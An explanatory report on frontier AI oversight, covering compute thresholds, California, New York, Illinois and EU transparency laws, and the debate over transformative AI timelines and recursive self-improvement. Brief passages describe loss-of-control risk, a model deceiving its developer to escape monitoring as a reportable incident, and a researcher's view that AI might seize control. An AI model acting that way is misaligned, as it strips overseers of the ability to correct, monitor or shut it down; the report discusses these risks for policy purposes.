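# Frontier AI oversight proposals and disagreement about transformative AI timelines

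## What is frontier AI oversight, and why does timing matter to it?

Frontier AI oversight is the rules, inspections and legal powers that governments use to supervise the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. It is a narrow part of AI policy. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who held a series of workshops on the subject in 2023, noted that algorithmic discrimination, disinformation and job losses mostly do not come from the most advanced models, so rules for frontier models would do little to address them.

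An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. A frontier model is one of the most advanced at a given time. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, counted seven in May 2026: one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. Policy writers also use "frontier" for any model above a set level of danger, and over time the two definitions cover different models. A model from 2026 that can help someone make a weapon will still be able to do so in 2030, when it will be far from the most advanced. Toner and Fist preferred to base law on the first definition, because they thought the most useful early regulation would let governments see what was coming.

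### From training to release

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in text that covers nearly the whole internet (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers show it good answers, reward it for responses that people prefer, and set it problems on which it improves by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. When lawmakers first took an interest, pretraining used roughly 99 per cent of the computation. By mid-2025, industry observers put post-training's share at 10 to 20 per cent and expected it to rise. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, learned through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, and models of this kind do better on many tasks the longer they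 run. Some of a model's ability therefore now depends on computation that its users pay for after training.

Developers test a model for dangerous abilities and hire people to try to break its safeguards, which the industry calls red-teaming. The larger companies also publish a safety framework, which describes the severe risks they test for and what they will do if they find them. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that if dangerous properties emerge, they will do so during training, when a model's abilities are still changing and hard to measure.

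A company's staff usually use a finished model before anyone outside sees it, to write code, run experiments and help develop the next model. The company can then offer the model over the internet but keep the weights, so that it can still withdraw the service. It can limit access to chosen customers, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in spring 2026 with models so good at hacking that they wanted selected organisations to repair their software before a wider release. It can also publish the weights, after which it has no practical way to take them back.

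Few firms can afford to build a frontier AI system. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that one costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten American firms are building them. Frontier oversight looks feasible in large part because there are so few firms to oversee.

### The risks that most proposals target

Anthropic (2026), in a framework for legislation, names four categories of severe risk, and most other proposals cover much the same ground:

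- In a cyberattack, a model finds and exploits weaknesses in software, such as that of a bank or a power grid, faster than defenders can repair them.
- A model could help someone without specialist training to make or spread a biological weapon.
- Loss of control means that a model acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot correct it or shut it down.
- Automated AI research hands the work of improving AI to AI models, which could bring on the other three dangers sooner and leave people unable to follow what they are building.

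The evidence for these risks is uneven. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that his company's Claude Mythos Preview model had put the cyber risk beyond doubt. He expected biological risks to follow, perhaps soon, and serious problems of control some time after that. Amodei sells the technology he is warning about, and readers disagree about whether that makes his warnings more or less credible. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea of a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build the models and how societies govern them, a view that anyone who favours oversight must at least partly share.

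Automated research leads to the idea of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI models build better AI models, which can then help build even better ones. "Full RSI" means doing this with no human intervention or understanding. A partial version already exists. Sexton reports that AI wrote nearly all the code for Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex, though writing a product's code is a much smaller task than designing the next model.

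### Where a rule can attach

A legislature can regulate the AI company itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour this approach, by analogy with banking, because some dangers do not come from the properties of any one model. For example, a firm might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. A legislature can also regulate training runs by requiring a safety plan or a licence before any run above a certain size.

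Whether oversight rules cover a model used only inside a company depends largely on how they define deployment. California's frontier AI law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the duty to publish a report at deployment does not cover a model that only staff use. Separate provisions deal with internal use. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would count internal use as deployment and apply the same standards and inspections to it. ARI's reason is that models have already reached dangerous levels of ability inside companies before any public release.

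Public release is the most familiar point at which to apply oversight. Before release, the law can make a company publish its test results, submit to an outside examination or obtain approval. After release, it can require accident reports, restrict the model's use or make the developer pay for damage.

Any oversight law has to define whom it covers. It usually does this with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Computation is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication, and the common thresholds are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10²⁶, and 20,000 such chips running continuously would need about two months.

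| Law or proposal | Training computation | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP; officials can add smaller models | None |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Training cost of at least $100 million |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| ARI | At least 10²⁶ FLOP | At least $100 million spent on training in the past year |
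| Anthropic | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | AI revenue above $500 million a year, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan (sample wording) | None | More than $1 billion a year on frontier research and development |

Toner and Fist give the case for thresholds based on training computation. Among models of the same type, computation tracks ability closely, officials can measure it fairly easily, and a high threshold spares small developers. They also foresaw evasion, which they compared to splitting bank transactions to stay under the $10,000 at which American banks must report them. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, beat many frontier models at writing software even though it almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. A fixed threshold also covers more models each year as computing gets cheaper.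 Sexton cites a projection of 239 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, up from a handful in mid-2025. The spending and revenue tests in the table keep the law limited to large firms when the computing threshold no longer does.

### Acting before harm and after it

Some rules apply before anyone is harmed, including safety frameworks, tests, approvals and security standards, while others, chiefly fines and lawsuits for compensation, apply afterwards. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, and liability leaves the choice of precautions to the people who know the model best. But a developer cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the firm is worth, and payment cannot reverse an epidemic. Anthropic says it chose its four categories partly because the harm would be hard to undo.

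Rules that act beforehand have a different weakness, because they only work if someone knows what to look for. Amodei writes that the form of the risks was so unclear in 2023 and 2024 that detailed legislation might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Incident reporting falls between the two approaches, since one accident can warn of a larger one. SB 53 requires companies to report four kinds of incident. Three involve injury or other harm that has already happened, and the fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

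### How the debate reached this point

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories did not pause. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required frontier developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and would have let the state's attorney general sue for damages. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A milder successor, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first frontier safety law in the country, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York passed its own transparency law, the RAISE Act, in 2025, and Illinois followed in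 2026. Serious federal action began in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported that the order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The process is officially voluntary, though ARI wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on criteria it had not specified. Congress moved more slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Later that month the White House announced a further order and a nonbinding accord with the industry. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that six companies agreed in December, under the accord, to hire outside safety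 auditors by the end of the month. By then Congress had three substantial frontier bills before it, and Democrats, who had called for legislation, were due to take control of both houses in January 2027.

### Why the date matters

Much of the argument over these measures is about timing. Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, though definitions differ. Amodei prefers the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which describes a capability rather than an effect on society. The capability could exist for years before factories, hospitals and ministries changed much, so two people who give different dates may just be forecasting different events. A timeline is a person's estimate of when a stated capability or effect will arrive. Ideally it is a probability distribution, such as a 10 per cent chance by 2028 and an even chance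 by 2035, because a single year doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is.

Suppose a statute takes three years to put into effect, because Congress must agree on it and an agency must then hire engineers, set standards and begin inspections. If the danger is ten years away, the inspectors will have seven years of practice before it arrives, but if it is two years away, they will start a year late. When the date is uncertain, the chance that the law is ready in time is P(*T* > *L*), where *T* is the time until the danger and *L* is the time the law needs. Someone who sees a 40 per cent chance of the danger arriving within three years should therefore give the three-year statute a 60 per cent chance of being ready in time. If the same person sees only a 10 per cent chance of danger within one year, a law that needs one year has a 90 per cent chance. For someone who expects no danger for twenty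 years, the faster law has almost no advantage.

Real delays vary a good deal. SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced, helped by groundwork from the failed SB 1047. The SAFE AI Act, one of the federal bills of December 2026, would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt a model almost at once. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in June 2027, those measures would begin in December 2028.

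Danger may come in several waves, so a law that misses the first can still help with the next. A hasty law can also go out of date quickly. California vetoed SB 1047 in the same month that o1 appeared, and had the bill become law, its computing threshold would have started to become outdated almost immediately. One response is to preserve optionality, a government's ability to choose well later, by building knowledge, staff and legal powers now. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) compare five American proposals in *AI Governance at the Frontier* and recommend something close to this, investing first in what many of the proposals need, such as people with the right skills. They did not compare the proposals on when to govern, because the proposals rarely discussed the order in which their measures should come.

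## Why do informed people disagree about when transformative AI will arrive?

By late 2026 some well-informed people expected AI to surpass the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work within about a year. Others expected AI to change society over several decades, much as electricity did. Some of this disagreement is about wording, because the two groups are often predicting different events. The rest is about how much of its own development AI can take over, how much that would speed up progress, and how quickly the rest of the economy would follow.

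### The main forecasts

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that "powerful AI", which he describes as a country of geniuses in a datacenter, was likely if scaling laws held for another year or two. That would put its arrival between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Scaling laws describe how a model's general ability rises as its developer uses more computation, and Amodei cites more than a decade of evidence for them. His forecast is conditional on that trend continuing, so readers who doubt that it will have no reason to accept the date.

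The AI Futures Project, a small research group, expects much the same and publishes its method. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. The group published its latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November 2026. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all say that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

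The November forecast relied heavily on a report about Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Other people also changed their minds because of the report, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected their reactions. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought AI systems might seize control within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

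Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known advocates of the view that AI's effects will arrive over decades, as people and institutions learn to use it. (This Narayanan is not the one who compared American governance proposals.) They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

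Larger groups mostly fall in between. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. It also surveys superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the forecasts of several such groups. Superforecasters and the public expected the slowest progress, AI experts expected faster progress, and the heads of AI companies expected the fastest. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, the median date for artificial general intelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus was February 2033 in early September 2026, two months before METR's report.

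### What the dates refer to

The AI Futures Project's first milestone is the "automated coder", which arrives when the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The superhuman AI researcher comes later, when the company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. It is followed by AI that beats top experts at virtually every task, and then by superintelligence, which is far better than any human at virtually all of them. These milestones all describe what a model can do, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor are forecasting what happens to society.

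Informed people even disagree about whether an AI that masters one skill would quickly master others. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that many people with long timelines accept that AI may soon automate AI research. They doubt that an AI that excels at this research would quickly become an excellent lawyer, biologist or general, because that might require data that someone has to collect slowly in those fields. Evidence from inside an AI company cannot settle whether they are right.

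People who agree about the technology can still disagree by decades about when AI will be transformative. Suppose Ana and Ben both expect that by the end of 2028 a model will do any desk job as well as a leading expert, and that organisations will have rebuilt 5 per cent of the economy's work around such models. Both would call AI transformative once that share reaches 50 per cent, which takes about 3.3 doublings. Ana thinks the share will double every year, so she expects transformative AI in early 2032. Ben thinks hospitals, courts and factories will need eight years for each doubling, so he expects it in 2055. Testing a model in 2028 could not show which of them is right, because they disagree about how fast organisations will rebuild their work around it.

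### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The group first based its forecasts on METR's "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. But nobody knows how long a task a model must be able to complete before it can replace a programmer, and people disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon will come more easily than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing one parameter, which governs whether the trend speeds up, could move the AI Futures Project's forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model used 8 parameters instead of 33 and predicted near-complete automation of AI research around 2032.

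In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two more ways of estimating the date, one from AI companies' revenue and one from "coding uplift". Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate. In its simplest form the calculation is:

months until automated coder = *d* × log₂((*U*₁ − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1))

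Here *U*₀ is today's uplift, *U*₁ is the uplift at which a company could do without human programmers, and *d* is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, used 2 for today's uplift, 20 for the target and 5 months for the doubling time. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The forecast date depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026, and starting from that figure brings the date forward to autumn 2027. METR had found between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study of programmers, and starting from 1.04 pushes the date back to spring 2030. Neither figure is very reliable. People tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them, and METR thought its result was too low because programmers who expected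 AI to help were less willing to take part.

The full model adds growth in computing power and staff, and the speedup from automating research. It also needs an estimate of how fast AI acquires "research taste", or judgement about which experiments are worth running. Lifland and Kokotajlo use the same model but disagree, partly over this estimate. When Lifland put his own value into Kokotajlo's version, the time from automated coder to superintelligence rose from 1 year to 1.75 years. He attributed much of their disagreement about the earlier milestone, the automated coder, to intuition.

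The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts later and then earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports a similar shift for Lifland.

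The November update moved the dates earlier again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused around 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched this speed-up, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

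The agreement between these methods is less reassuring than it looks, because most of them rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic, and a mistake in either would shift several of the dates together. The group also could not confidently explain why its earlier model had been so far off.

### The case for a feedback loop

The shortest timelines depend on recursive self-improvement. AI progress requires research and computation for experiments, and models can already do part of the research.

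Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on two opposing effects. Better models make each round of improvement quicker, but the improvements that remain may be harder to find. Suppose the first round takes a year. If each later round takes three-quarters as long as the one before, ten rounds take less than four years. If every round takes a year, they take ten years, and if each takes a tenth longer than the last, they take about sixteen. In that last case, progress would slow down even with AI doing all the research.

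Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, June 2026), published by the company's in-house institute, says that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. It also says that the length of task models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven. In March 2024 the company's best model could do software tasks that take a person four minutes, and two years later its successor could do twelve-hour tasks. On CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce the results of published research, scores rose from about 20 per cent to nearly full marks in fifteen months. *When AI builds itself* concludes that Claude already matches skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it also says that recursive self-improvement has not happened and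 is not inevitable.

In September Anthropic published figures for research as well as coding. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August, up from none in February. "Leading" means Claude can finish most of a task from a general instruction, with a person supervising. In about 90 per cent of cases, Claude did at least large chunks of the work under close direction. Roughly 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at the company.

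These numbers show that AI does a large and growing share of the work at one company. They are weaker evidence of how fast the models are improving as a result, because lines of code and tasks completed measure effort.

### Narayanan's reply

Narayanan responded to the September figures in a Substack note. He welcomed Anthropic's openness but thought readers were treating several separate steps as one. A researcher may delegate a task to a model and still have to direct and check the model's work. A company may automate every task of a certain kind and still need people to run the process that connects those tasks. Automating that process may not speed up the field's progress. Faster progress with AI's help is also different from AI improving itself, and self-improvement need not lead to an intelligence explosion.

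Narayanan's main evidence comes from software engineering. A year earlier, many people had expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, output would grow enormously and programmers would lose their jobs. Many companies have since roughly reached that level of automation. They release software somewhat faster, but they still need programmers, and it is unclear how much users have gained. He also lists problems that are only now becoming apparent, including poor code, hard-to-maintain programs, and burnout.

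In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide software engineering into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. AI has shortened the building stage, but they argue that better models alone will not automate the other two.

If AI makes a share *p* of a project instantaneous and leaves the rest as it was, the whole project goes at most 1/(1 − *p*) times faster. Automating half the work can at most double the speed, and automating 90 per cent can raise it at most tenfold, because people still have to do the last tenth. Narayanan expects some of the work to remain with people. He writes that AI can take over anything people understand well enough to specify, but that the work between tasks is essential and hard to define. In Anthropic's figures, the share of work at the highest level of automation, with no human supervision, was still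 zero.

Narayanan has a second objection, which would apply even if AI did all the work. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. Researchers who all consult the same few models may also end up with the same few ideas. He thinks it is too early to tell whether this will hold back the companies that rely on AI for research.

The software precedent is good evidence against assuming that automated tasks lead straight to an explosion, though Narayanan says that it guarantees nothing. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because a laboratory trying to raise a model's test scores can check its results without waiting for customers. An ordinary software firm has to find out what its customers want and persuade them to change how they work. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that his framework holds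 unless something like recursive self-improvement interrupts it. He and the AI Futures Project agree that full recursive self-improvement would radically change the outlook, but they disagree about how much we can infer from today's automation about how close it is.

### How much faster is AI research going already?

METR's November report addresses the link in Narayanan's chain between automation and faster progress. If METR is right, automation has already sped up progress at Anthropic. Because progress depends on computation as well as people, researchers would have to become far more than 1.7 times as productive to produce an overall speed-up of 1.7.

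Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then came to doubt how much of the acceleration was due to AI. One alternative explanation is that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. METR had ruled out larger training runs as a major cause, but not this. Tadepalli calculates that if computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, progress would go 1.24 times faster with no extra help from AI. He also thinks a sensible company would increase that computing power, because researchers who can design experiments faster need more chips to run them on.

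He also distrusts what staff say about their own productivity. In informal polls on Slack in October 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported that AI made them up to twelve times faster. Tadepalli calculated that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best models, and he doubts that its researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount, or 30 per cent of its computing power, to keep the latest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli estimates from those answers that AI makes researchers about 1.3 times faster, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 per cent.

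That estimate probably understates AI's total contribution, because OpenAI's researchers were comparing new models with an older one that already helped them. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. He also cites Google DeepMind, whose latest Gemini models caught up with rivals on public tests, although its reported research automation looked closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. Catching up should have been difficult if automated research already gave a company a decisive advantage. The acceleration at Anthropic looks real, but the public evidence does not show whether AI caused most of it.

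### How quickly abilities spread

Narayanan and Kapoor think most of AI's benefits and risks come from putting it to use, so their argument for slow change would hold even if research sped up enormously. They looked at about fifty kinds of software that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they might commit another crime. Most still used simple statistical methods that were decades old. Where mistakes have serious consequences, organisations want methods they can understand and test. One tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

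Learning from the real world also takes time. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars learned through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and improving, but that took over two decades because a crash can kill someone. Drug trials and economic policies are also slow to learn from, because nobody can run millions of them overnight.

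Early figures can be interpreted as showing either fast or slow adoption. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, a faster uptake than that of the personal computer. But most of them used it only occasionally, and it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most cautious users. Hospitals were slow to buy prediction software, but in one study 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without waiting for their hospital to adopt it. A general model needs far less installation than the specialised systems of the 2010s. The group also doubts that the speed of learning has a fixed limit. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so a model that learned as efficiently from experience would not need twenty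 years of data.

More importantly, the group argues that the first effects do not require the whole economy to change. Its scenario depends on AI laboratories, governments and armed forces using the most advanced models. The laboratories face little regulation and are very good at using AI. This is a strong reply about when dangerous abilities will exist, but weaker support for the claim that AI will soon remake medicine, construction or the courts. A doctor who consults a chatbot still works in a hospital with the same beds, laws and staff. One company could therefore have a dangerous capability while the rest of the economy is still adopting AI slowly.

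### How earlier forecasts turned out

Todd checked 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters and the public did worst. AI experts came closer but were still too slow. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and a reader would have done well by assuming that what they promised in six months would take six to eighteen. Todd included his own forecasts, most of them made for LEAP:

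| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task completed with 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
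| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. Their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-written solution to one of the prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

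Other reviews found that forecasters were more accurate, or that optimists had expected progress too soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a survey of forecasts for one year's test results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7, though forecasters were 20 points too low on a test of hacking. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, and by August the group's estimate was 70 to 90 per cent. They were grading their own work, but the result they reported was unfavourable to it.

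Todd's misses are also less independent than they appear in the table. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast results halfway between the old trend and the new one, so when the faster trend continued, forecasts on many different tests were too low for the same reason. The record is a good reason to distrust anyone who assumed that progress would soon slow down, but it does not show that the same people will underestimate progress over the next ten years, when the supply of chips, money or data could change the trend.

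It is even weaker evidence about when society will change, because both sides expected what has happened so far. Most forecasters, Todd among them, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies the same, and so, for the most part, does *AI 2027*, in which the main events take place inside laboratories before they reach everyone else.

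Revenue is the closest measure in the table to a social effect, because customers have to find the product worth paying for. It was well above what the superforecasters expected. Even so, $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's yearly output, and a company can pay for AI long before changing how it works.

Bold predictions about work have a poor record, though the sample is tiny. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an anonymous website that tracks the most prominent claims, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four of them wrong. The one correct forecast, an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, was about a capability rather than work. The misses included predictions that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and, from Amodei, that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025.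 *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote 80 per cent of the code in Anthropic's own products, so Amodei's forecast was late by months at the company that makes the tool. Eighteen months of test scores cannot show how late it will be for hospitals and government offices.

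## What do transparency laws require, and are they enough?

Transparency laws make frontier developers publish their safety plans and test results, and report serious incidents to officials. American states have enacted three frontier safety laws, all of which rely mainly on disclosure. People who disagreed about timelines could support these laws because they put little burden on developers and left governments free to do more later.

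### The laws in force and the laws on their way

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York and Illinois adapted much of its wording for their own laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amended version that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable ones) began to apply in August 2025, and a code of practice describes how developers can meet them.

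| Law | Who is covered | Start | Deadline for incident reports | Whistleblower protection | Largest fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | January 2026 | 15 days | For staff who handle serious risks | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | January 2027 | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
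| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Registration in January 2027; safety frameworks in January 2028 | 72 hours | For staff who handle serious risks | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, or of smaller models that officials name | August 2025 | Depends on severity | In the code of practice | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

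Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the state laws cover any developer whose models are available in those states, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world.

The states define catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also result from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The EU also counts large-scale manipulation, rights violations, infrastructure disruption and environmental harm, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International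 Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

### What a developer has to do

In all three states, a large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in revenue) must publish a safety framework and follow it. AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The company can change its framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Following the framework was a voluntary commitment before SB 53 and is now a legal requirement in California.

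The developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model. Smaller frontier developers need to give only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

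Developers do not have to publish a transparency report for a model they use only internally. Large developers must, however, send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. California lets a company choose another reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois require the state agency to approve any other schedule. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

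California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in the same way but set different deadlines. If a developer realises that its model has deceived it to escape monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, the developer has 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois but 15 days to tell California. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

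SB 53's new whistleblower protections apply only to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who trains models but has no such responsibility can still report a violation under California's general whistleblower law, but SB 53 gives that engineer no new protection for warning about something dangerous but legal.

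New York's act has no whistleblower provisions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California's SB 53 and Illinois's law both require an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates for the employee and quarterly summaries for directors, although the same law firm describes Illinois's channel as an improvement on California's.

The states' fines are tiny for the companies most likely to pay them. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $100 billion in yearly revenue by July 2026, and a company with half of that takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The EU could fine such a company up to 3 per cent of its revenue, or $1.5 billion. The states' fines for failing to publish or report apply only to large frontier developers, and only the attorney general can sue to collect them. A smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces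 no such fine.

### Why lawmakers began with disclosure

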